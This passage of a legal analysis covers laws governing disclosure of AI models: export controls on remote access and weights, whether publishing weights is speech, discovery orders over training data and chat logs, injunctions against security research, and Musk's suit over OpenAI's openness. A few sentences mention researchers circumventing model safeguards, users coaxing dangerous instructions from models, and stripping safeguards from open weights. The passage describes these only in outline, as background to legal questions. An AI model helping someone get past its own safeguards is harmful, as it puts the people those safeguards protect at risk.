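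That broke with the department's past position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had it. Even the 2025 rule did not restrict remote use. Its guidelines for data centres, reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), allowed them to offer access to AI models through an API, the interface other programs use to send requests.

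The word "technology" was also a problem, because the 2018 act defines it as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick did not identify what the two models were necessary for. The definition in the regulations does mention "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and had nothing to do with AI.

The government's best reply is that a model's answers can be as useful as its weights. If a foreign spy agency can get a working attack program from Fable 5, it may not care where the weights are. A licence rule could reasonably cover that program if it met the definition of a controlled item. That would justify restricting certain answers, or users likely to ask for them, but it does not follow that a Canadian who asks for help with a legal brief has received an export. Lawfare similarly distinguishes weights, outputs and access, and describes weights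 as the clearest fit for export control.

Someone who is only allowed to use a model may still obtain its weights, because weights can leak through an interface. The 2025 guidelines required data centres to limit how quickly information could leave through each interface. If someone might extract the weights in six months or less, the data centre could offer access only through a narrow, secured API. This rule addressed leaks without treating every user as a recipient of the weights.

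In November 2026, BIS took the more conventional route of restricting remote access to computing power by controlling chips. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips that a data centre will use to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China.

### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of a project. All its developers except the founder worked from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction. It argued, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). In its filing it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing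 access to Fable AI model* (2026).

After the government withdrew the order and Legion regained access, the company voluntarily dismissed the case. No court decided whether remote use is an export or whether the order was lawful.

In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), Legion's founder later supported Protect Democracy's FOIA suit over the White House's testing rules. He swore that the government had never disclosed its criteria for suspending the models, restoring them or choosing the trusted partners. In June, he had filed his own FOIA requests about the export limits. The first agency to respond refused to expedite his request after 58 days, more than three times the length of the suspension.

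### Publishing controlled weights

If a developer received a letter like Lutnick's and then posted the weights on a public website, the exclusion for published material would seem to take the weights outside the regulations. The power in section 744.22(b) would then not reach them either, because it covers only items subject to the regulations.

This exclusion probably did not give Anthropic "a plausible out" on the facts of June 2026, although an essay from the Harvard Law Review suggested that it did. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but they could not download it, and offering a model as a service is different from publishing its weights. To use the exclusion, Anthropic would have had to release the weights to the public, which would have made little sense as a response to a complaint that the model was too easy to misuse.

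The government could argue that the upload is itself an export, because the weights were still unpublished when it began. But the history of the exclusion for published information favours the developer. Commerce wrote exceptions to that exclusion for encryption software and gun files, which it would hardly have needed if it could already stop people from posting them. The 2025 rule also expressly excluded published weights, and its data-centre guidelines stated that they did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

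The interim power in the 2018 act is less certain. Officials might claim it lets them control a technology despite the exclusion, because the exclusion is only a regulation. The developer would answer that an agency must follow its own regulations until it changes them. No court has ruled on this, and few companies would want to risk prosecution to get a ruling.

WilmerHale notes that whether an open-weight model counts as published depends on its licence terms. As with the virologist's method, a developer may need an export licence to share weights confidentially with foreign researchers, but not to post them publicly.

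### An exception for dangerous weights

The Commerce Department could close this gap with an exception to the exclusion for published material, as it did for files that are ready to load into a 3D printer to make a gun. That test works because it is clear what counts as a gun. Almost any weights file is ready to run, so a similar test would cover a harmless translation model as well as one that writes software for cyberattacks.

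The exception would therefore need a separate definition of the hazard. If it relied on a capability test, officials would have to specify the tasks, the score that counts as dangerous, the tools the model may use and who runs the test. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical parameters in a temporary control category, 0Y521, so that all developers would know what concerned the government. This would have been better than the letter to Anthropic, but a category for unpublished models still could not stop publication without the exception.

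People make modified copies of models by fine-tuning or quantizing them (storing the numbers less precisely to shrink the file). The 2025 rule covered modified foreign-made weights. An exception would need a similar provision, with some limit so that a small model trained on a few of a larger model's answers would not count as a copy. It would also have to settle whether weights that a thief posts online count as published. If they do, a theft ends the control, but otherwise every later researcher who handles the files may be breaking the law.

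An export control would also need to account for what is already available. The floating threshold in 4E091 was one attempt to do this. A better rule would compare the model's dangerous abilities with those of published models, including foreign ones, and lift the restriction when the difference became small.

An exception for weights would also restrict Americans more than the gun rule appears to. Defense Distributed can still send its files to Americans, but an open-weight developer relies on strangers around the world to copy and improve its model. Limiting downloads to Americans would be almost the same as not releasing the model, and any American could undo the limit by reposting it.

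The voluntary testing framework that followed Executive Order 14409 has so far excluded open-weight models, though officials told companies in August 2026 that they were considering including them, according to The Daily Signal. Tech Brew suggested that these models were likely left out because users can strip the safeguards from open weights, so a safety review would achieve little. But that is a reason to test the models without their safeguards, and to do so before release, while developers can still decide whether to publish the weights.

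### Whether publishing weights is speech

A court reviewing such an exception would first have to decide whether publishing weights is speech. No court has settled this, and the best authorities concern other kinds of code and data.

The argument that the First Amendment protects weights starts from the idea that weights are information. They record patterns that a developer extracted from a large body of text, and researchers publish them so that others can check and build on their work. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court saw a strong argument that records of doctors' prescriptions were speech, although a lower court had compared such records to a commodity like beef jerky. On this view, weights can be speech even if a person needs a computer to make sense of them, just as a recording can be speech even though listeners need a machine to play it.

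The opposing argument is that weights are functional, much like object code. Nobody wrote the individual numbers to express anything, and almost everyone who downloads them wants to run the model. A court that saw weights as purely functional could follow Judge Krause's 2026 opinion in the New Jersey gun-file case and hold that the First Amendment does not cover them.

But her test depends on how people use the code and what it communicates, so it would probably give different answers for different releases. A university team that posts weights with a paper, so that other scientists can examine how the model stores facts, could offer a judge some evidence that the weights communicate ideas. A company that posts a compressed copy for customers to install would have much less evidence of that. The encryption cases from around 2000 are some help to the university, but they concerned source code,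 which programmers read, unlike weights.

The argument that weights are functional seems stronger when the file is considered alone than when the government explains why it is dangerous. If a model can break into computers by itself, the harm comes from what the machine does. If the worry is that the model will explain how to grow a virus, the harm depends on a person reading the explanation and acting on it, which is much closer to an ordinary dispute about dangerous writing. A licence rule aimed at automated hacking would therefore be easier to defend than one aimed at biological advice, even if both covered the same weights.

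If publishing weights is fully protected speech, a rule requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint. Older Supreme Court cases on film censorship, especially *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), require a licensing scheme for speech to set short deadlines, provide prompt review by a judge, and put the burden of proof on the censor. An open-ended order like Lutnick's, applied to publication, would have little chance of surviving in court. If weights are purely functional, the First Amendment does not apply, and the developer can argue only about the limits of the 2018 act.

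A court might well follow the Second Circuit's 2001 decision on the DVD program and treat weights as partly expressive but let the government regulate what they do. BIS would then face intermediate scrutiny, as in the encryption cases, and evidence that similar weights were already public would badly weaken its case. A rule could survive if it relied on a tested capability, compared the model with published ones and offered a quick appeal, all of which a good rule would need to do anyway.

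### When export law blocks a promised disclosure

Export law can override a duty to disclose, as well as restrict people who want to disclose. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, but Anthropic stopped providing it because the government had threatened penalties. Similarly, if a developer has promised its weights to a Canadian partner and needs an export licence, it cannot lawfully deliver them until it gets one, even if the contract is valid.

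Agency policy allows the same result, because the OMB memorandum on sharing AI code does not require sharing that export rules prohibit. But export law is a much weaker reason for refusing to publish. As long as the exclusion for published material covers weights, export rules generally do not restrict a public release, so an agency that has to post a model online cannot use them as a reason to refuse. An American university could be unable to keep a promise to send its weights to a laboratory in Rotterdam but free to keep a promise to post them online. If Commerce removed dangerous weights from the exclusion, the university could need a licence for both.

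## Court orders to disclose and court orders not to publish

A judge can order a company to show technical secrets to its opponent in a lawsuit, or order a researcher not to disclose a weakness she has found. In both cases the judge, who is rarely an expert in the technology, has to decide how dangerous the information is, sometimes within a day.

### What an opponent can demand

In an American civil case, each side can demand documents and data from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Suppose attackers use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for releasing the model with weak safeguards. The hospital's lawyers ask for the developer's safety tests, the source code of the safeguards and the model's weights.

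Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery requests to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The judge considers how much is at stake, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, whether the hospital could get it elsewhere, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. The request for the safety tests would easily meet this standard. The weights are relevant too, but the developer can argue that the hospital could learn what it needs by sending the model questions. If the judge orders production anyway, a developer that refuses risks sanctions, which can include losing the case.

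The developer's main protection is a protective order, which a judge can grant under Rule 26 for good cause to protect "a party or person from annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense". That list does not obviously include the danger that a stranger might misuse the material. The rule does mention trade secrets, so a developer would normally rely on the commercial value of its weights, much as an agency uses FOIA's Exemption 4. But Rule 26 gives the judge far more discretion than FOIA does, and a judge who believed the weights were dangerous would probably find good cause to restrict them.

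### Protective orders and inspection rooms

Protective orders usually sort material into tiers. The most sensitive tier is often "attorneys' eyes only", meaning the opponent's outside lawyers and approved independent experts may see it but the opponent's own staff may not. The side that owns the material learns each expert's name and employment history in advance and can object.

Source code often has stricter terms. The federal court for the Northern District of California, where many AI companies are based, publishes a model order for cases involving highly sensitive technology. Under that order, the owner puts the code in a locked room, on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or other machines. The experts can read and search the code there but cannot copy it. They can ask for limited portions on paper for a court filing or an expert report.

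Protective orders are a form of managed access that judges have used for decades. Under these orders, unlike voluntary schemes, a judge can punish a lawyer or expert who breaks the rules. A protective order does not replace an export licence, so a foreign expert may still need a licence to see controlled source code, even in a locked room.

The public has no general right to see what the parties exchange in discovery. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court let a judge bar a newspaper from publishing information it obtained through discovery in a suit against it. The newspaper could still publish the same facts if it learned them some other way.

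Different rules apply once someone files the material in court. The public generally has a right to inspect court records, so that people can check what a judge relied on. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit required "compelling reasons" to seal papers attached to a motion that could decide the case, but only good cause for papers attached to an ordinary discovery dispute. A trade secret can be a compelling reason, but the party that wants secrecy still has to ask the court to seal the material, page by page if necessary. A careless filing can put the information online before anyone makes that request.

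### The state secrets privilege

The government can keep some evidence out of a case altogether. The leading decision, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it.

Under *Reynolds*, only the government can claim the privilege, and the head of the responsible department must claim it formally after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. If there is, the privilege holds no matter how much the other side needs the evidence. A judge may accept the claim without reading the document, as the Supreme Court did in *Reynolds*.

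In hindsight, that was a mistake. The daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report in 2000. It contained no design details of the secret equipment, but it recorded failures in the aircraft's maintenance that would have helped the widows' case. The widows had settled long before for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

The privilege can also prevent the government from recovering money. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and demanded that the contractors return about $1.35 billion. The contractors replied that the government had caused the delays by failing to share what it already knew about stealth. No court could try that defence without exposing military secrets. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that neither side could recover from the other, so the contractors kept the money but did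 not receive the further $1.2 billion they claimed.

*General Dynamics* was about a government contract. A suit between private parties usually continues without the secret evidence, but the judge may dismiss the claim if the defendant would need that evidence for a valid defence. The hospital's suit could be dismissed this way if the developer said that classified government tests had found the safeguards adequate, and the government refused to release the results. The judge might then decide that the developer could not fairly defend itself. The developer could not invoke the privilege itself, no matter how dangerous its model was.

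### Training data and user logs

Copyright suits have produced most of the orders against AI developers so far. In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed with the company on terms for inspecting its training data. They had to inspect it in a secure room at OpenAI's office, on a computer with no internet connection. Visitors signed a non-disclosure agreement and left their phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but could not copy the data into them. In January 2025, a judge in the same litigation ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a dataset it had used to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

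Experts who examine evidence on an opponent's machines depend on the opponent to preserve their work. The New York Times and other newspapers, which sued OpenAI in New York, searched the company's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up for them. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their results. They did not allege that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

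The longest dispute in the New York litigation has been over users' conversations with ChatGPT. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended for new logs in September. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes her orders as an attempt to balance openness about AI systems against data privacy.

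The newspapers then asked for a sample of the logs, to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered to search 20 million conversations and hand over those that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, with users' identities removed. Conversations that did not copy any articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had failed to explain how its users' privacy was at risk given the protective order. Wang refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his ruling that the orders were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

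Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that OpenAI holds tens of billions of such logs, so the sample was a tiny fraction. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter to stop its models from repeating protected text. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the same order covered portions of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, some of which had already become public in Elon Musk's suit against the company.

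OpenAI's reported objections were about privacy. Removing names from the logs protects users, but any dangerous instructions a user had coaxed from the model would remain. The protective order limits who can read them, though its drafters were probably not thinking about that risk. A developer that knew of such conversations could ask the judge to let it remove them or to limit access to one expert.

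In a separate suit by music publishers against Anthropic, a magistrate judge in California ordered the company in 2025 to produce a sample of five million prompts and answers. The judges in both suits relied on sampling and confidentiality rather than giving the plaintiffs everything the developers had stored.

### Whether a judge would order weights handed over

No reported court decision appears to have ordered an AI developer to give its model weights to an opposing party. Copyright plaintiffs have had little need for them. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, based on their answers to simple prompts. A plaintiff who can prove copying by prompting a model will find it hard to show that a request for its weights is proportional.

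A developer that accused a rival of stealing its model would have a better argument for disclosure. An expert might need to compare the two sets of weights directly, because models trained on similar data can also give similar answers. But neither company would need to see the other's weights, because a judge can appoint a neutral expert, who could compare them in a secure data centre and report only how closely they match.

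The locked-room model needs some changes for AI model weights. An expert can read source code on an ordinary computer, but would usually have to test a large model on the developer's machines. The order would have to stop the developer's staff from reading those tests, because they might reveal the opposing party's legal strategy. It would also need to limit what the expert took away, because a large volume of carefully chosen outputs could help someone train a copy of the model, whereas a few printed pages of source code pose little risk.

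A judge should hesitate to order a developer to let a full copy of closed weights out of its control, because lawyers' offices are not designed to keep out foreign intelligence services. This caution is unnecessary if the developer has already published the weights.

### Demands from regulators

Regulators can demand documents without first filing a lawsuit. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed subpoenas to both companies in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Neither report suggests that the FTC has asked for model weights.

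A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, so a judge can review it before the company hands anything over.

When the FTC obtains material by compulsion in such an investigation, the FTC Act exempts that material from disclosure under FOIA. The exemption depends on how the agency got the material, so it covers a dangerous test result as well as a trade secret. But the FTC can share the material with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential, the agency cannot use the act to withhold material from Congress, and it can use the material in its own cases. If a document from an investigation becomes part of a lawsuit, the ordinary rules on sealing apply.

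### Three attempts to stop security research

Companies and agencies also go to court to stop people from publishing information. Judges responded very differently in three cases about electronic locks and fare cards.

In March 2008, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands found serious weaknesses in the MIFARE Classic, a chip used in transport cards and building passes. They immediately told the Dutch government and the manufacturer, NXP, and planned to publish in October. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) said it withheld further details in the meantime and sent NXP the article in confidence in June. It also offered to let an arbitrator settle the publication date, but NXP did not accept, according to Computable. NXP sued in July.

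The court in Arnhem briefly imposed a ban on speaking, which lapsed when it ruled for the university on 18 July (Computable, *Krakers ov-chipkaart mogen publiceren*, 2008). The judge relied on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* explains that a restriction had to serve a pressing social need, which NXP had to demonstrate convincingly. The judge found that the researchers had acted with due care and that any damage would come from NXP's decision to sell a flawed chip.

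NXP had a reasonable answer to that last point. One of its executives told Tech Monitor that a software company can issue a patch immediately, while a chip maker cannot. NXP expected some customers to need years to replace their systems. It is fair to blame the manufacturer, but a break-in would harm people who had no part in designing the chip.

### The Boston subway case

Three weeks after the Dutch ruling, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were due to give a talk in Las Vegas about the Boston subway's fare cards, one of which used the same chip. They met the transit agency on 5 August, five days before the talk, and later gave it a short confidential report. The agency sued on 8 August under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

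According to the hearing transcript in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al* (2008), Judge Douglas Woodlock of the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts pressed the students' lawyer, Jennifer Granick, on what their talk would add. She said that most of the material was widely known and that the students would leave out a detail an attacker needed. Woodlock replied that there was no reason to give the talk if everything in it was known, and that anything it added might direct hackers to the right place to look.

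His second point was an example of Bostrom's attention hazard. But his argument would apply to almost any security research, since every talk adds something. It would have been better to compare how much the talk helped an attacker with how much it helped other transit systems with similar cards. Woodlock barred the students for ten days from sharing information that would materially help someone attack the fare system.

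The agency had meanwhile filed the students' slides in court without sealing them, and they soon spread online. *MIT students' report makes security recommendations to T* (Baxter and Bray, 2008) reported that the filings also included the confidential report, which the students had never intended to present. The court papers revealed more than the talk would have, according to Dark Reading's *MIT Presentation on Subway Hack Leaks Out*. The agency then asked the court to limit the order to non-public information.

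Judge George O'Toole took over the case and at first left the order in place. He also allowed the agency to demand the students' class paper and the software they had planned to release. The students objected that a government agency was using discovery to review academic work before publication. On 19 August O'Toole lifted the order and refused the agency's request for a five-month ban.

EFF, the digital rights group that represented the students, called the original order unconstitutional. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), O'Toole held that the hacking statute probably covered sending code to a computer, not giving a talk to people. He also doubted that the agency had shown the $5,000 loss the statute required. He mentioned the public interest in such discussions but did not decide the First Amendment question.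 The agency dropped its claims against the students in October, and by December they were helping it improve the system.

### Volkswagen and the car immobiliser

In 2012 Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege found a weakness in Megamos Crypto, a system that stops a car from starting without the right key. They told the chip's manufacturer that November and planned to present a paper in August 2013. Volkswagen, which had installed the system in millions of cars, did not hear about the paper until May. It sued in England, where Garcia had taken a job.

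On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss barred the authors from publishing the algorithm but allowed them to publish the rest of the paper. According to Communications of the ACM, he recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". Under English law he had to be very slow to restrain publication before trial unless the claimant would probably win. Motor Law's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013) explains that he thought Volkswagen, or Thales, the company that devised the algorithm, probably would.

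His reason was the source of the algorithm. The researchers had extracted it from software rather than by taking the chip apart. A Bulgarian company sold the software to people who repair cars, and nobody could say how the company had obtained the algorithm. Birss called its origins "murky" and held that the researchers should have realised that it probably came from a breach of confidence.

He also criticised them for refusing to delay, and dismissed their appeal to "responsible disclosure" as self-justification. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson answered him in a critique that Barnold Law (2013) reproduces at length. They explained that responsible disclosure means warning the manufacturer in advance and setting a fixed date for publication, since without a date the manufacturer has little reason to hurry. They put the usual notice at six weeks for software flaws and six months for hardware,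 and the researchers had given nine months.

Carolina and Paterson are right about the term and the notice. Their argument is weaker on Volkswagen's position, since the chip maker had apparently not passed on the warning and Volkswagen could not begin to respond until May. They also wrote that there were lawful ways to get the algorithm, including examining the chip, which would have cost about €50,000. That makes the secret look less secure than Volkswagen claimed, but it also means the researchers could have avoided the main problem in their case by spending more money.

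The authors withdrew the paper, and Verdult gave a talk that August without the details. In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, Verdult, Garcia and Ege published a notice with a digital fingerprint of the full text so that they could later prove what they had written. *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair* (King and Henderson, 2015) announced the publication of the paper, which came out two years late. According to Bitdefender, Verdult said the final version left out one sentence.

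### What separated the three rulings

| | MIFARE (2008) | Boston transit (2008) | Volkswagen (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the claimant feared | Fare fraud and break-ins | Lost fares | Car theft |
| Notice before planned publication | About seven months | Five days | Nine months to the chip maker, under three to Volkswagen |
| Source of the information | The researchers' own study of the chip | The students' research, with known techniques | Software of uncertain origin |
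| Free expression | The main ground for allowing publication | Left undecided when the order was lifted | Outweighed by the risk to cars |
| Outcome | Published on schedule | Talk cancelled, slides already public | Published in 2015, less one sentence |

The source of the information was probably the main reason the Dutch and English judges disagreed. NXP could not accuse the Dutch researchers of using somebody else's breach of confidence, and Volkswagen's claim would have been much weaker without that accusation. The text of the law does not explain the disagreement, because both judges applied the same article of the same convention. Nor does how much notice the researchers gave, because the Boston students gave the least and the order against them lasted only ten days. Communications of the ACM questions whether Volkswagen would have won in the Netherlands, but the MIFARE ruling does not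 settle that, since the Arnhem court never had to consider information from a questionable source.

The judges also disagreed about who was responsible for the harm. The Arnhem court held NXP responsible for the flaw, while the London court was concerned that publication could lead to widespread theft of cars that already had the flaw. But according to Bitdefender, the software containing the algorithm had been available online since 2009, so a determined thief did not need the paper. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, objected that criminals would carry on as before while honest people would not learn what was wrong. Motor Law replied that Volkswagen and Thales now knew about the flaw and could fix it, although that was little comfort to people who already owned the cars.

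All three rulings were interim decisions, and none of the cases went to a full trial. Judges ruling before trial tend to favour delaying publication, as Judge Warren did with the hydrogen bomb article. Delay makes more sense when someone will use the time to repair the flaw, as the transit agency promised to do in five months, than when the order has no end date.

### Publishing flaws in AI models, or the weights themselves

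A researcher who found a way around a model's safeguards could face a similar suit. Lawfare argues that the American and British hacking laws often fail to separate malicious hacking from good-faith research, and so discourage useful work. O'Toole's reading of the American statute would protect a researcher who only described the method in a talk, but it might not protect the way she had tested it.

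The right amount of notice would depend on how the developer distributes the model. For a closed model, a delay of days should usually be enough for the developer to change the safeguards. An open-weight developer's position is closer to NXP's, because a longer delay would help it warn users but would not make the copies they hold safe.

If someone stole a closed model's weights and a third party wanted to post them, the developer would probably sue under trade secret law. *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003) gives some support for such a suit. The Supreme Court of California held that the First Amendment did not bar an order against posting computer code that was still a valid trade secret. In 2004, the lower court set the order aside because so many people had already posted the code that it was probably no longer secret. A developer would therefore need to go to court before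 the weights had spread, possibly the same day if they were on a popular file-sharing network.

An English judge might restrain publication even more readily. Birss held that academics should have been suspicious of software sold openly by a company with a website. Someone who downloaded the weights of a famously closed model from an anonymous account would find it much harder to claim she thought they were legitimate.

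## Contracts that promise openness

A company can have a duty to disclose its technology because it promised to. If a foundation gives an AI developer $5 million in return for a promise to publish the weights of its next model, the payment makes that promise a contract. Even if the developer was given nothing in return, its promise can be binding if somebody reasonably relied on it, under a rule called promissory estoppel. A blog post in which the developer says it believes in open models would probably not create a duty to publish the weights.

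Before publishing, the developer finds that the model can break into hospital networks. Contract law has no general exception for dangerous information, so the developer needs either an exception in the agreement or one of the ordinary defences. State law mostly governs these defences, but many American courts follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the rules.

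### Getting out of a promise to publish

A court will not enforce a contract term if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if a public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Judges look for such policies mainly in statutes and earlier decisions. The developer could point to the laws against hacking. The foundation would reply that those laws punish people who break into computers, that no statute generally forbids publishing weights, and that the White House's 2025 AI plan encouraged open-weight models. The foundation would probably win. The developer would have a stronger defence if it had promised the weights to a customer that had said it meant to attack somebody's network.

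A change in the law after the contract is signed gives a firmer excuse. Suppose the developer has agreed to deliver weights to a company in Toronto on 20 June, and on 12 June the Commerce Department starts requiring an export licence. The developer is not liable for the delay if it did not cause the problem, did not agree to bear that risk, and makes a reasonable effort to get the licence. If the department drops the requirement on 30 June, the duty to deliver normally resumes. A non-binding request from officials to hold the model back would be a much weaker excuse than an order.

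The judge also has some discretion over the remedy. American courts usually award money for a broken contract and order the party to perform it only when money would be inadequate. If a hospital chain has paid $2 million for a copy of a model and the developer refuses to deliver it, the judge can award the extra cost of adapting a similar open-weight model. If nothing similar exists, the chain has a better case for an order to deliver the model. But the judge can still refuse an order that would cause unreasonable hardship to people outside the contract, such as those whose computers the model could attack.

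This discretion over remedies is the best protection against a danger that no legislature has dealt with yet, because the judge can consider the particular model. Even if the judge doesn't order publication, the developer has broken the contract and has to pay. The foundation is harder to compensate than the hospital chain, because it paid for a benefit to the public and its own loss is hard to price. That is a reason to order publication. If the judge refuses, the foundation may get little more than its money back.

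### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI is the nearest thing to a contractual demand for a leading developer's technology. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. His first complaint, filed in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024, alleged that he had made a "Founding Agreement" with fellow founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Under this agreement, he said, OpenAI would be a non-profit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with human-like ability across many tasks, for the benefit of humanity. It would also be open-source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", and would not keep its technology secret for commercial reasons.

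The complaint relied partly on OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which says the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". That wording only weakly supports a firm duty, because "will seek" and "when applicable" leave the directors wide discretion.

Musk sued for breach of contract and promissory estoppel, among other claims. He asked the court to make OpenAI uphold the agreement and to determine whether GPT-4 might be AGI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024). The second request mattered because Microsoft's exclusive licence, as Musk described it, covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. Fortune (2024) reported that he also demanded that OpenAI continue to publish all its research. That demand might have extended to weights because, according to the complaint, OpenAI's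 early practice was to give the public its "designs, models, and code".

OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". In a public reply, OpenAI said Musk had understood that its mission did not mean open-sourcing AGI. It quoted an email exchange in which Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

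Sutskever sent that email in January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's founding, and gave a safety reason. He argued that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe one. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". The email is good evidence that Musk knew OpenAI might become less open, though it gives little support to the idea that safety was the only consideration on either side.

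OpenAI's later explanations also mixed safety and commercial reasons. In 2019 it cited the risk of misuse when it released GPT-2 in stages. In 2023 it withheld the design of GPT-4, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models in its technical report. Musk alleged that the secrecy was mainly commercial, but only "on information and belief", meaning he did not claim to know it first-hand.

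The agreement Musk described allowed secrecy for safety and forbade it for profit, but he did not say that it covered a decision made for both reasons, and he did not identify who would judge the hazard. A court enforcing it would have had to work out from emails and testimony which motive mattered more, and possibly whether GPT-4 was dangerous enough to justify the secrecy. A better clause would name the tests a model must pass before release and an outside reviewer to settle disputes about them.

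### What the jury decided

Musk withdrew the state suit in June 2024 and sued in federal court that August. He still complained about openness, but his legal claims changed. OpenAI (2025) asked the judge in October 2025 to reject claims of fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property to be used for a particular charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that no such trust existed and that Musk had no standing to enforce one.

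After the trial, the judge dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI to breach the trust. He wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman removed, and OpenAI's restructuring as a more conventional company reversed. News reports of the trial do not mention any request for an order to publish a model.

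On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued after the three-year limit. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form.

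The court therefore never decided:

- whether the founders made a binding agreement, or created a charitable trust, with a duty of openness;
- whether any such duty covered model weights as well as research papers and code;
- whether safety justified keeping GPT-4 closed, or who was entitled to judge that;
- whether a judge would order a developer to publish a model or only award money.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would have difficulty, because his deadline to sue was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. No ruling on an appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Even a successful appeal might settle only the date on which the limitations period began.

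The time limit for suing is a particular problem for promises of openness, because a developer can become less open gradually. OpenAI delayed releasing part of GPT-2, offered GPT-3 through a paid service in 2020 and then kept GPT-4's design secret. A donor may look unreasonable for suing at the first step but be too late by the last. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, also note how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a non-profit to its purpose. State attorneys general can usually enforce charitable trusts, but California's declined to join Musk's suit. California and Delaware instead negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring, which left the non-profit with a 26 percent stake.

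### Copyleft licences and models trained on code

A copyleft licence lets anyone use and change a program, but requires anyone who distributes it, or a program based on it, to offer recipients the source code on the same terms. The best-known example, the GNU General Public License (GPL), defines source code as the form of the work preferred for modifying it.

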